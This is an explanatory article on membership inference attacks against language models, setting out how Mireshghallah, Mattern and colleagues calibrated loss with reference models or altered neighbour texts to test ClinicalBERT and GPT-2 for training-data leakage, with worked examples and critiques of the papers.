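# Niloofar Mireshghallah's membership inference research on masked and causal language models

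## Membership inference and why a model's loss alone misleads

Membership inference is the task of working out, from a trained model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Privacy researchers use it to gauge how much a model leaks about the texts it learned from, which matters when those texts are hospital notes or private messages. A model's loss on a text is not enough to settle the question, because it can be low for reasons unrelated to training. Two papers changed how researchers run this test on language models. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compares the model's score for a text with a second model's score for it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) drops the second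 model and compares each text with slightly altered copies of itself.

Niloofar Mireshghallah, a computer scientist who works on privacy in language models, co-wrote both papers while at the University of California San Diego. The papers list Mireshghallah as Fatemehsadat; Mireshghallah used to publish under a legal first name, Fatemeh, and now goes by Niloofar. The Future of Life Institute's profile lists Mireshghallah as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, which fits the August 2026 start announced by CyLab, the university's security institute.

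### Language models and loss

A causal language model, such as GPT-2, learns to predict each word from the words before it. Given "the patient was treated for", it spreads its probability over words such as "pneumonia" and "sepsis". A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Given "the patient was ___ for pneumonia", it should put most of its probability on "treated". Training a masked model usually means hiding a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text.

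Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large general collection of text, such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set, as when a hospital trains BERT on its own notes. Private data often enters at this second stage.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. The loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so a word with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a word with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The loss of the text is the average over its words, which is low for "thank you very much" and high for a list of unusual surnames. A causal model's loss includes every word in order. A masked model's loss includes only the hidden words, so it depends partly on which words the tester hid.

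### The membership game

Researchers define the test as a game. The version that Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, put forward goes roughly like this:

1. A trainer draws texts from some population and trains the target model on them.
2. The trainer flips a fair coin. On heads, the trainer picks a random text from the training set (a member). On tails, the trainer draws a text from the population at large (a non-member).
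3. The attacker receives the text, queries the model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The attacker's level of access to the model varies. Mattern and colleagues assume the attacker can see the model's probabilities, and therefore its loss, but not its weights.

If an attacker reliably wins this game, the model is leaking information about its training data. Members and non-members come from the same population, and a coin flip decides which kind the attacker sees, so an attacker without the model would be right half the time. Doing consistently better requires information from the model, which means that training on a text left a trace an outsider can detect. This argument holds only if the two pools are alike. If every member dated from 2019 and every non-member from 2023, an attacker could win by reading the dates, a problem that later complicated tests on pretrained models.

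Although a successful attack shows that a model leaks information about its training data, an attack that does no better than random guessing doesn't rule out leakage, because the attack itself may be bad. Much of the disagreement before 2022 stems from this ambiguity.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it, whereas in extraction the attacker tries to make the model produce training text they don't have. Nicholas Carlini and co-workers combined the two techniques by drawing more than half a million samples from GPT-2 models, then using a membership test to pick out the ones most likely to be memorised.

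Learning only whether a note was in a hospital's training set can still do harm, because it can reveal that the person described was a patient there. But the attacker must already have the note, or part of it. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, concede that this limits the practical threat, and defend the test mainly as a standard way to compare models.

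### Scoring an attack

An attack normally gives each text a score, and the attacker labels every text above a chosen threshold a member. Suppose four members score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four non-members score 8, 3, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, the attacker flags three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 cuts these rates to 25% and zero.

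The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well an attack works without fixing a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

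For privacy, the most relevant measure is the true positive rate when false positives are rare. The coin flip makes members half of all cases, but members rarely make up that much of a real attacker's candidates. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. An attack that catches 80% of members at a 10% false positive rate flags 800 members and 9,900 non-members, so more than nine in ten accusations are wrong. An attack that catches only 20% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate flags 200 members and 99 non-members, so about two-thirds of its accusations are right.

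An average like AUC can hide this entirely. Suppose one attack identifies a quarter of the members with certainty and guesses on everything else, while another does the same for a quarter of the *non-members*. Both have an AUC of 0.625. At a 1% false positive rate, though, the first catches about 26% of members and the second about 1.3%, so only the first is much of a threat.

Mattern and colleagues therefore report results at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Mireshghallah and colleagues mostly use 10%, which is lenient by this standard, but they also report results at 1%.

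### The loss attack and its flaw

The simplest attack uses the loss directly. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the text x, written L(x), and calls the text a member if

L(x) < γ

where γ is a threshold. The idea comes from overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference to work. (Sufficient is not the same as necessary: a model that barely overfits on average could still give away particular texts.)

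There are two common ways to set γ. Jagannatha and colleagues use the average loss on the training data, which assumes that the attacker knows that average. The other way is to compute losses on texts known to be non-members and choose the γ that gives a chosen false positive rate.

Neither choice helps with the main problem, which is that loss mixes two things together. One is whether the model trained on the text. The other is how predictable the text is to begin with, and this second part is usually much larger. A stock phrase has a low loss even if the model never saw it, and an odd sentence can keep a high loss after the model has trained on it. Invented numbers for four sentences from hospital notes make the point:

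| Sentence | In training data? | Loss | Difficulty | Loss minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient resting comfortably overnight." | Yes | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| "Patient tolerated the procedure well." | No | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| "Brought own kettle, declines ward tea on principle." | Yes | 3.3 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| "Fell off a borrowed unicycle at a wedding." | No | 4.2 | 4.1 | +0.1 |

No loss threshold correctly separates the members from the non-members here. A strict threshold of 0.75 misses the kettle sentence, while a looser one of 3.5 catches both members but wrongly flags the sentence about the procedure as a member.

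Real data show a similar pattern. Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked one model that had been trained on notes with the patient's name added to the front of each training sample. Names are close to random, which makes these samples hard to predict, and their average loss was 2.14, compared with 1.61 for ordinary samples. The non-members had no names added, and the threshold that flagged 10% of them was a loss of 1.32. Most of the training samples had losses well above this threshold, so the loss attack caught 7.8% of the members, fewer than the 10% that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate.

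Mattern and colleagues cite a related criticism from Carlini and co-workers, that when loss attacks reach good accuracy, they do so mostly by recognising non-members, which is the harmless kind of success in the comparison of two attacks above. When Mattern and colleagues tested the loss attack on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news summaries, it caught 3.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 0.10%, the same as random flagging would.

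### Calibration

The remedy in both papers is to subtract the part of the loss that comes from the text being easy or hard. Write d(x) for the difficulty of the text. The attacker now calls x a member if

L(x) − d(x) < γ

In the last column of the table, a threshold of −0.25 separates members from non-members without error. The kettle sentence looked like a non-member on loss alone, but it now ranks as the most likely member of the four because its loss is much lower than expected for such a strange sentence.

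Ideally, d(x) would be the loss on x if the same model had been trained without x. An attacker can't measure that from the finished model alone, so they have to approximate it. Mireshghallah and colleagues use the loss of a reference model, a second model that did not train on the texts being tested, while Mattern and colleagues use the target model's average loss on altered copies of the text.

Calibrated attacks need an accurate estimate of d(x). In the invented example, training changes the loss by less than one unit, while difficulty varies by more than three, so an error of one unit in the estimate would be larger than the effect of training. Most of the argument over these attacks is therefore about where d(x) comes from and what the attacker needs to compute it.

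### What researchers believed before 2022

Hospitals had a practical reason to care about masked models in particular. BERT, a masked model, was the usual choice for medical text, training it was expensive, and researchers wanted to share the trained models. US law forbids sharing notes that identify patients, but it was unclear how risky it was to share a model trained on such notes.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patient information from BERT models they had trained on about 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. Patient names had been removed from the notes, so they filled the blanks with made-up names before training. When they gave a model a patient's name and had it rank possible diagnoses, a standard-size model reached an AUC of 0.61 on diagnosis codes.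 Ranking the same codes by how common they are, ignoring the patient, reached 0.93. They also trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal representation of a name whether that name had appeared in the notes. It scored 0.508 and 0.501 on two models trained on the notes, and 0.498 on an ordinary BERT that had not been trained on them.

This is decent evidence that simple probing fails, but rather weak evidence that the models were safe. The experiments mostly tested for links between names and illnesses, and only about 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's last name, so the models had few such links to memorise. Lehman and colleagues wrote that stronger methods might succeed, suspected that models like GPT-2 would memorise more, and advised releasing only models trained on notes with identifying details removed.

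Jagannatha and colleagues ran membership tests on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and GPT-2, all trained on hospital notes. They measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For individual texts, the highest leakage was about 7%, from GPT-2 under attacks that used the model's internals. BERT leaked less than GPT-2, although the two are similar in size. The researchers attributed this to random masking, because the attacker hides different words from those hidden in training, which makes the comparison less precise.

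If random masks make the attacker's measurement noisier, a low score could mean either that BERT memorised less or that the attack measured memorisation poorly. The choice of threshold also makes the results hard to interpret. A threshold at the average training loss flags roughly half of all members, so a gap under 10 points means it also flags around 40% or more of non-members. Results in that range are very weak evidence about whether an attacker could confidently identify a few patients.

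Mireshghallah and colleagues describe this literature as partly inconclusive and partly wrong. They list Jagannatha and colleagues, Vakili and Dalianis, and Nakamura and co-workers among those who concluded that masked models memorise little sensitive data and are more private than generative ones. This is a bit harsh on Jagannatha and colleagues, who did rank masked models as less leaky but called leakage of up to 7% "non-trivial" and thought clinical models should aim for less than 1%. They also found more leakage when they averaged the loss over all of a patient's notes, and signs that patients with rarer diseases were more exposed.

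The criticism of the method is better supported. These attacks relied almost entirely on signal from the target model and did not correct for how hard each text was to predict. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated the attack with calibration on the models that Lehman and colleagues had trained, to find out whether the models leaked little or the earlier attacks were weak.

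## Testing masked models against a reference model

Mireshghallah and colleagues built their attack as a likelihood ratio test, a standard statistical method for choosing between two explanations of the same data. For a text s, the explanations are:

- Null hypothesis: s comes from the general population of similar texts, and the target model did not train on it.
- Alternative hypothesis: s comes from the target model's training set.

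The test compares how probable s is under each. The target model supplies the probability under the alternative, because it learned from the training set. A reference model, which learned from other texts in the same field, supplies the probability under the null. The score is

L(s) = log [ p(s; reference) / p(s; target) ]

If the target model gives the text s a higher probability than the reference model does, L(s) is negative. The attacker calls s a member when L(s) is at or below a threshold t, so low values indicate membership, as they did with loss.

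A causal model could go straight into this formula. A masked model can't, because it does not define the probability of a sentence.

### From filling blanks to scoring sentences

Multiplying a causal model's word probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, but this generally doesn't work for a masked model, because each of its probabilities depends on the words on both sides. Those probabilities may even be inconsistent with one another.

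Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, give an example of how a masked model's predictions can contradict each other. Suppose every sentence has two words, and each word is either *a* or *b*. When the first word is hidden, the model gives a 99% probability to a copy of the second. When the second word is hidden, it gives each option 50%, whatever the first word is. The first prediction implies that the words are closely linked, while the second implies that they are unrelated. No set of probabilities for the four possible sentences fits both, and training a masked model does not rule out such conflicts.

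Their way around this is to treat the masked model as an energy-based model. Such a model gives each text an energy E, a single number that is low for plausible texts, and converts energies to probabilities like this:

p(s; θ) = exp(−E(s; θ)) / Z(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters. Z(θ) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(−E) over every possible text, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens alone.

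Luckily the ratio test doesn't need it. Putting the energy formula into L(s) gives

L(s) = E(s; target) − E(s; reference) + [log Z(target) − log Z(reference)]

The part in square brackets is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the text s, so it shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The attacker sets the threshold from the scores of other texts, so they can drop the bracketed part.

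That leaves the choice of E. Mireshghallah and colleagues copy the masking used in training:

1. Hide a random 15% of the tokens in the text, rounding up.
2. Run the model and add up its losses on the hidden tokens.
3. Repeat with other random masks and take the average.

In principle the average covers every possible mask, but even a 20-token text has 1,140 three-token masks, so they average over 10 random ones.

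The final score is the target model's loss minus the reference model's loss, which is ordinary calibration. The energy argument gives a reason to treat this difference as a likelihood ratio, but subtracting would be sensible to try without it, and the attack is justified mainly by how well it works. The exact procedure doesn't seem to matter much. Hiding one token at a time, which is closer to what Goyal and colleagues did, gave slightly better results in the main experiment (an AUC of 0.916 instead of 0.900).

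An invented example shows the difference from the loss attack. The target model trained on "Patient says her parrot noticed the wheeze first and has been imitating it since Tuesday." It did not train on "Patient seen and examined this morning, lungs clear, no acute distress, continue current plan." The attacker hides three words in each:

| | Parrot sentence (member) | Routine sentence (non-member) |
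|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | parrot, wheeze, imitating | examined, clear, distress |
| Probabilities from the target model | 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 |
| Probabilities from the reference model | 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.90 |
| E(s; target) | 5.30 | 0.84 |
| E(s; reference) | 9.21 | 1.02 |
| L(s) | −3.91 | −0.18 |

The loss attack picks the routine sentence because its loss under the target model is far lower, while L(s) picks the parrot sentence because the target model predicts it much better than a model that was not trained on it does.

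The attacker sets the threshold t from the scores of known non-members. With 1,000 non-members and a tolerable false positive rate of 10%, t is the 100th lowest score.

### The attack on ClinicalBERT

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested the ClinicalBERT models that Lehman and colleagues had trained on MIMIC-III notes. As the reference, they used PubMed-BERT, which had been trained on about 4 billion words of biomedical text but no MIMIC-III notes. They trained no models themselves, and the computation took 18 hours on one graphics card.

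For members, they took 4,072 sequences from 99 patients in the training set, repeating the draw ten times and averaging the results. For non-members, they took 4,072 sequences from 89 MIMIC-III patients whose notes the models had not trained on. The main results are for sequences of 20 to 60 tokens and the standard-size model:

| Measure | Loss attack | Reference-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, single sequences | 0.662 | 0.900 |
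| Members caught at a 10% false positive rate | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, all of a patient's sequences together | 0.915 | 0.992 |

The paper describes the attack as 51 times more powerful than the loss attack at a 1% false positive rate (the rounded figures give 55). This multiple is misleadingly large because the loss attack did about as well as random flagging, and almost any working attack would look much stronger by comparison. The 60.4% figure is more informative. It means that for most of the training sequences tested, the model's behaviour differed enough from the reference model's to distinguish them from 99% of the non-members.

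Jagannatha and colleagues had measured low leakage from BERT, but their attack used only the target model. On Lehman and colleagues' models, adding a reference model turned a weak signal into a strong one. At least for these models, the signal had been weak largely because of the attack, so the earlier low measurements are less reassuring than they seemed.

Short sequences (10 to 20 tokens) were harder to attack. The AUC fell to 0.830, and the attack caught 43.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate. (Three tables in the paper's appendix swap the "short" and "long" headings, so the figures here follow the main text.) Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest this is because longer texts are more distinctive. Another likely reason is that each mask hides only two or three tokens in a short sequence, which makes the measurement noisier.

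Model size made little difference to the attack's success. The AUC was 0.900 for the standard model and 0.905 for a large model that trained for longer. Mireshghallah and colleagues read this as a hint that larger models memorise more. But at a 1% false positive rate the order reverses, and the attack identified 60.4% of members on the standard model and 56.2% on the large one. Both gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion.

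The attack also held up with a poorer reference. Replacing PubMed-BERT with ordinary BERT, which had no special medical training, lowered the AUC only to 0.883, and the share of members caught at a 10% false positive rate from 79.2% to 71.5%. This matters in practice because anyone can download ordinary BERT. (Mattern and colleagues later found the choice of reference to be more of a problem on GPT-2.)

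Finally, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which samples the attack would flag, to find features that the exposed texts had in common. The most predictive feature was the number of characters that are neither letters nor digits, such as asterisks and dashes. On new samples, 69.2% of the classifier's positive predictions were correct, while about 44% of all the samples were exposed. They conclude that texts full of symbols are more prone to memorisation. But PubMed-BERT was trained on published biomedical text and may just be bad at predicting the punctuation of hospital notes, which would lower L(s) for such texts whether or not the target model had memorised them.

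### Checking the result

The paper reports that 88.9% of accusations were correct at the 10% setting and 98.5% at the 1% setting. Those figures assume that half the candidates are members. The paper's figures imply actual false positive rates of 9.9% and 0.92%. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate texts, of which only 100 were in the training set. At the 10% setting, the attack would flag 79 members and about 980 non-members, so about 7.5% of its accusations would be right. At the 1% setting, it would flag 60 members and about 91 non-members, so about 40% would be right, far below 98.5%. That is still a serious leak, since a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

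*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that most clinical privacy tests are also limited because they require the attacker to already hold part of the patient's record. Mireshghallah and colleagues say that membership inference is not enough for a full privacy analysis. They want to add reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the training text, and property inference attacks, which try to learn facts about the training set as a whole.

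Membership inference results can also depend heavily on whether members and non-members came from the same population. In a second version of the test, the paper uses i2b2, a different collection of medical notes, simply as another source of non-members. With the same target model and source of members, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose from 0.662 to 0.812, and from 0.915 to 1.000 when it used all of a patient's notes. The most likely explanation is distribution shift. The model probably predicts MIMIC-III notes better than i2b2 notes in general, so the attack partly detects which collection a note came from. Averaging over a patient's notes makes any such difference easier to see, whatever its cause.

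The reference-model attack's AUC instead fell slightly, from 0.900 to 0.881, when the non-members came from i2b2. This is some evidence that the attack doesn't rely on the same shortcut.

The main test may also be affected by other differences between members and non-members. Lehman and colleagues trained only on the 27,906 of 46,520 patients whose names appeared in their notes. These patients accounted for 82.6% of the notes, an average of about 45 each, compared with about 14 for the other patients. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe their 89 non-member patients only as people whose data the models had not trained on. If these 89 were patients whose names did not appear in their notes, they probably had shorter stays and different kinds of notes from the members. This is an inference from how Lehman and colleagues built the training set, and the effect could be small. The paper does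 not include one possible check, which is to run the same attack on a model trained on neither group. Any AUC above 0.5 would then have to come from differences between the patients.

The name-insertion test is the least convincing result. On the model trained with patients' names added, the reference-model attack reached an AUC of 0.960, while the loss attack dropped to 0.561. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the reference model corrects for the difficulty the names add. But only the members had names added. The target model was trained on thousands of sentences that open with a name, while nothing in PubMed-BERT's training made a name likely there, so a name at the front would probably lower L(s) even for a patient who wasn't in the target model's training data. Some of the 0.960 may therefore come from detecting the format. A fairer test would have added invented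 names to the non-members too.

### A replication, and what the attack measures

Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data*, reran the attack with data and code that Mireshghallah shared. They got an AUC of 0.916, the same as the original result for hiding one token at a time. This confirms the calculation but can't settle the doubt about the 89 patients, because they used the same non-members.

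Their rerun also exposes a practical weakness in the threshold, which they set on i2b2 notes, aiming for a 10% false positive rate. On MIMIC-III notes, the attack then caught 54.8% of members with 99.0% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The 2022 paper also reports setting its threshold on i2b2, but its figures imply a 9.9% false positive rate on MIMIC-III. The published figures probably used a threshold that fitted the MIMIC-III notes. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, but an attacker without suitable notes from the right hospital can't be confident of the false positive rate. Here the error made the attack more cautious, but with another pair of hospitals it could make the attack less cautious.

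Vakili and Dalianis reran the attack mainly to study pseudonymisation, the replacement of real names with invented ones. They took the training sentences that contained names and swapped every name for a different one, so the model had seen each sentence, but not with that name in it. This simulates a case where a hospital replaces names before training and an attacker holds the original notes. The swap lowered the AUC only from 0.882 to 0.865. They conclude that the attack is a poor way to measure the privacy gained by removing names, because its results don't reflect that gain.

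Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, accept the result but conclude instead that replacing names doesn't protect a note from membership inference. They ran a different attack, which reached an AUC of 0.79 against a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes to notes, even though the classifier was trained on notes with identifying details removed.

These two readings are compatible. The attack tests whether the model has memorized a passage as a whole, and names make up only a small part of a passage. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that someone could extract a patient's name from the model, and removing the names does little to lower the AUC.

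Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, found something similar with an attack that needs less computation, on masked models they had fine-tuned on hospital discharge summaries. The attack counts how many words unique to one patient's records the model predicts. On RoBERTa Large, a bigger relative of BERT, it identified 31.1% of patients at a 1% false positive rate, and 26.6% when placeholders replaced names and other direct identifiers in the training data. On standard BERT, the rate rose from 10.9% to 15.3% with placeholders. Leaving identifying words visible throughout training, so that the model was never trained to predict them, cut the rate on RoBERTa Large to 2.3%. The attack assumes an auditor who has the training data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for ClinicalBERT.

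Not every medical model shows a signal of membership. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports that members scored only slightly higher than non-members in a test on a model of health records, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Larger masked models

The same subtraction has since been used in attacks on diffusion language models, which are much larger masked models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on one dataset, changing the mask moved the score for a single text by about 0.10 (one standard deviation). The average gap between members and non-members was only about 0.06, so with a single random mask the noise is larger than the signal. If the masks are roughly independent,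 averaging over ten cuts the noise to about 0.03, which helps explain why repeated masking is worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to the 2022 attack. Fine-tuning a model on hospital notes makes it better at hospital language in general, including notes it never saw. This general improvement on specialist words often causes the biggest gaps between the target and reference models, and a simple average doesn't separate it from memory of particular texts. Setting the threshold on non-members from the same hospital removes the average effect but not the variation, so a non-member note full of local jargon can still look like a member. Their own attack counts how often the target model beats the reference across many small groups of tokens, ignoring by how much, so that a few specialist words can't dominate the score. On a set of scientific papers, it reached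 an AUC of 0.850, versus 0.597 for a simple comparison with the reference model.

The best evidence that the reference model helps comes from Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*. They fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, on 1,000 documents at a time and tested whether attacks could tell those documents from 1,000 others in the same collection. Plain loss was close to guessing in five of the six collections, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54, so there was little sign of the kind of shift that inflated the i2b2 results. Their attack uses the model from before fine-tuning as the reference and hides the tokens that the reference predicts least confidently. It averaged an AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream, while a version without the reference model scored 0.609 and 0.638.

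## Testing causal models with slightly altered texts

A reference model can correct a target model's loss well only if it was trained on text very similar to the target's training data. Mattern and colleagues object that attackers rarely have such text, especially where privacy matters most. Few hospitals, for example, publish notes that an outsider could train on.

In the ClinicalBERT experiments, replacing PubMed-BERT with ordinary BERT as the reference model weakened the attack only slightly. Neither reference had trained on notes from the same hospital as ClinicalBERT, so the comparison couldn't show how much a closely matched reference would help. Mattern and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 and also designed an attack that needs no reference model.

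### How the neighbour attack works

A neighbour is a copy of a text with one or a few words replaced by plausible substitutes. "The film was great" is a neighbour of "The movie was great". If the target model never trained on the original, the two sentences should have similar losses, because they are about equally ordinary English. If it did, the original should have a noticeably lower loss than its neighbours.

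The attack has five steps:

1. For each word in the text, BERT proposes substitutes.
2. Each substitute gets a score for how well it fits.
3. The attacker keeps the 100 best substitutes from anywhere in the text, which gives 100 neighbours that each differ from the original by one word.
4. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the original and on every neighbour.
5. The attacker subtracts the neighbours' average loss from the original's loss, and calls the text a member if the result is below a threshold.

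Mattern and colleagues use BERT to find substitutes, with a technique from earlier work on word substitution. To replace "great" in "The movie was great", they leave the word in place but apply dropout of 0.7 to its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside BERT), which sets about 70% of those numbers to zero at random. BERT still has some information about "great", so it is more likely to suggest "good" or "fantastic" than "bad". If the word were hidden completely, BERT might well suggest "bad", which fits the gap but reverses the meaning.

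Because the original word is still partly visible, BERT often gives it most of the probability. The score corrects for this:

swap score = p(substitute) / (1 − p(original word))

Suppose BERT gives the original word, "great", a probability of 0.90 and the substitute "fantastic" 0.04. The score for "fantastic" is its share of the remaining probability, 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40. If at another position the original word has a probability of 0.20 and a substitute has 0.08, that substitute scores only 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, despite its higher raw probability.

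With n neighbours x̃₁ to x̃ₙ, the final rule is the usual calibration, with the neighbours' average loss as the measure of difficulty:

L(x) − [L(x̃₁) + … + L(x̃ₙ)] / n < γ

Here is an invented example with three neighbours for each text:

| | Squirrel sentence (member) | Stocks sentence (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The mayor blamed the blackout on a determined squirrel." | "Stocks closed higher on Friday as oil prices fell." |
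| Loss on the original | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Loss on neighbour 1 | 4.75 ("governor" for "mayor") | 2.05 ("ended" for "closed") |
| Loss on neighbour 2 | 4.50 ("outage" for "blackout") | 2.15 ("Monday" for "Friday") |
| Loss on neighbour 3 | 4.65 ("stubborn" for "determined") | 2.20 ("dropped" for "fell") |
| Average of the neighbours | 4.63 | 2.13 |
| Difference | −0.43 | −0.03 |

The loss attack would flag the stocks sentence as training data. With a threshold of −0.2, the neighbour attack flags the squirrel sentence instead, because changing any of its words makes the sentence much harder for the model to predict.

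The method assumes that a text and its neighbours would be about equally likely if the model had trained on none of them. Names and set phrases break this assumption. In "Manchester United won again", no substitute for "United" is nearly as likely as the original, whether or not the model trained on the sentence, so the sentence may look like a member when it isn't. Comparison with a reference model handles this better, since the reference model has probably learned the phrase too.

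### The experiment on GPT-2

Mattern and colleagues made three target models by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, separately on 60,000 news summaries from AG News, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. An equal number of texts from the same collection served as non-members for each model, so distribution shift is less of a concern than in the i2b2 test.

They compared the neighbour attack with the loss attack and with single-reference attacks. (The paper calls the latter "LiRA", a name that usually means a stronger attack that trains many models with and without each text.) The reference models were of three kinds:

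- The base reference is GPT-2 before fine-tuning, which anyone can download.
- The candidate references are GPT-2 models fine-tuned on related text that an attacker might realistically find. For news, one trained on other AG News categories and the other on a separate news collection. For Twitter, one trained on tweets about mental health and the other on tweets collected to study offensive language.
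- The "oracle" reference is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a third portion of the target's own collection. Few real attackers would have this.

Mattern and colleagues trained each reference model for several epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that produced the best attack. A real attacker couldn't make that choice without already knowing some of the target model's training texts, so the comparison, if anything, favors the reference models.

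The table gives the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the AUC:

| Attack | News | Twitter | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.50% / 0.64 | 2.08% / 0.60 | 1.06% / 0.52 |
| Base reference | 4.24% / 0.76 | 5.66% / 0.75 | 1.21% / 0.54 |
| Candidate reference 1 | 4.91% / 0.78 | 6.49% / 0.81 | not tested |
| Candidate reference 2 | 4.76% / 0.75 | 6.61% / 0.77 | not tested |
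| Neighbours | 8.29% / 0.79 | 7.35% / 0.77 | 2.32% / 0.62 |
| Oracle reference | 18.90% / 0.94 | 13.90% / 0.89 | 11.70% / 0.90 |

On news, the neighbour attack correctly flags about 4,970 of the 60,000 members (8.29%) and wrongly flags 600 of the 60,000 non-members. With the same number of false positives, the loss attack flags 2,100 members and the oracle reference 11,340. About 89% of the texts the neighbour attack flags are members in this test, where half of all the texts are members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 8% of the flagged texts would be members.

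Mattern and colleagues conclude that their attack consistently beats reference models under realistic assumptions. Their figures support this at low false positive rates. The fairest comparison is with the base reference model, since neither attack needs extra data, and their attack does better on all three collections. Its lead over the candidate reference models is large on news but small on Twitter (7.35% against 6.61%). It has no lead in AUC on Twitter, where it scores 0.77, the same as one candidate and below the other's 0.81.

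The paper also describes the neighbour attack as competitive with the oracle reference, which is true mainly at the strictest setting. At a 1% false positive rate, the neighbour attack catches less than half as many members as the oracle on news, and about a fifth as many on Wikipedia. At 0.01%, it catches more on news (0.29% against 0.16%), ties on Twitter at 0.28%, and comes close on Wikipedia (0.10% against 0.12%). But at that rate both attacks miss more than 99.7% of members, and the news threshold depends on six non-members, so small differences mean little.

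### How good a reference has to be

Mattern and colleagues also tracked how the reference attack improved as an oracle reference model was trained. They measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The news target model had a perplexity of 30.0 on non-members, compared with 56.8 for GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The reference attack worked best when the target and reference models had matching perplexities, and it overtook the neighbour attack only when they were almost the same.

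This helps explain why the base reference is weak, since it lacks the general improvement that fine-tuning gave the target. But the experiment varies how long the reference trained on ideal data and doesn't directly measure the effect of training it on the wrong data.

Later results show that neighbours don't outperform realistic references everywhere. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 and three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on three collections. Both the base and candidate references beat neighbours in all twelve combinations of model and collection. With GPT-2 on AG News, at a 1% false positive rate, attacks using neighbours identified 3.6% of members, compared with 9.2% using the base reference and 12.2% using a candidate reference. The two papers used different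 model sizes, training sets and text lengths, so it isn't clear what reversed the order.

Fu and colleagues also found a way around the original objection that attackers lack the data to train a reference model. They prompt the target model to generate text, then fine-tune a reference model on that text. Their full attack combines this reference model with altered copies of each text. On LLaMA fine-tuned on AG News, it reached an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.885 without the altered copies and 0.641 without the reference model, so most of the gain came from the reference model. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the original version of the target model.

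### How many neighbours, and how different

More neighbours give a steadier estimate of difficulty. On news, the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 2.98% with 5 neighbours to 4.57% with 10, 6.65% with 25, 8.19% with 50 and 8.29% with 100. With 5 neighbours, the attack did worse than the plain loss attack. On Twitter, the rate still rose from 6.63% to 7.35% between 50 and 100 neighbours. Using 100 neighbours requires 101 loss computations for every text.

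Changing more words made the attack worse. On news, the rate fell from 8.29% with one replacement to 4.09% with two and 4.18% with three, and Twitter and Wikipedia showed similar drops. Extra replacements probably make the neighbours less natural, so their losses are a weaker guide to the original's difficulty. The drop may also occur partly because the attack picks the 100 best pairs of substitutes, which are likely to reuse the same few words.

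### Differentially private training

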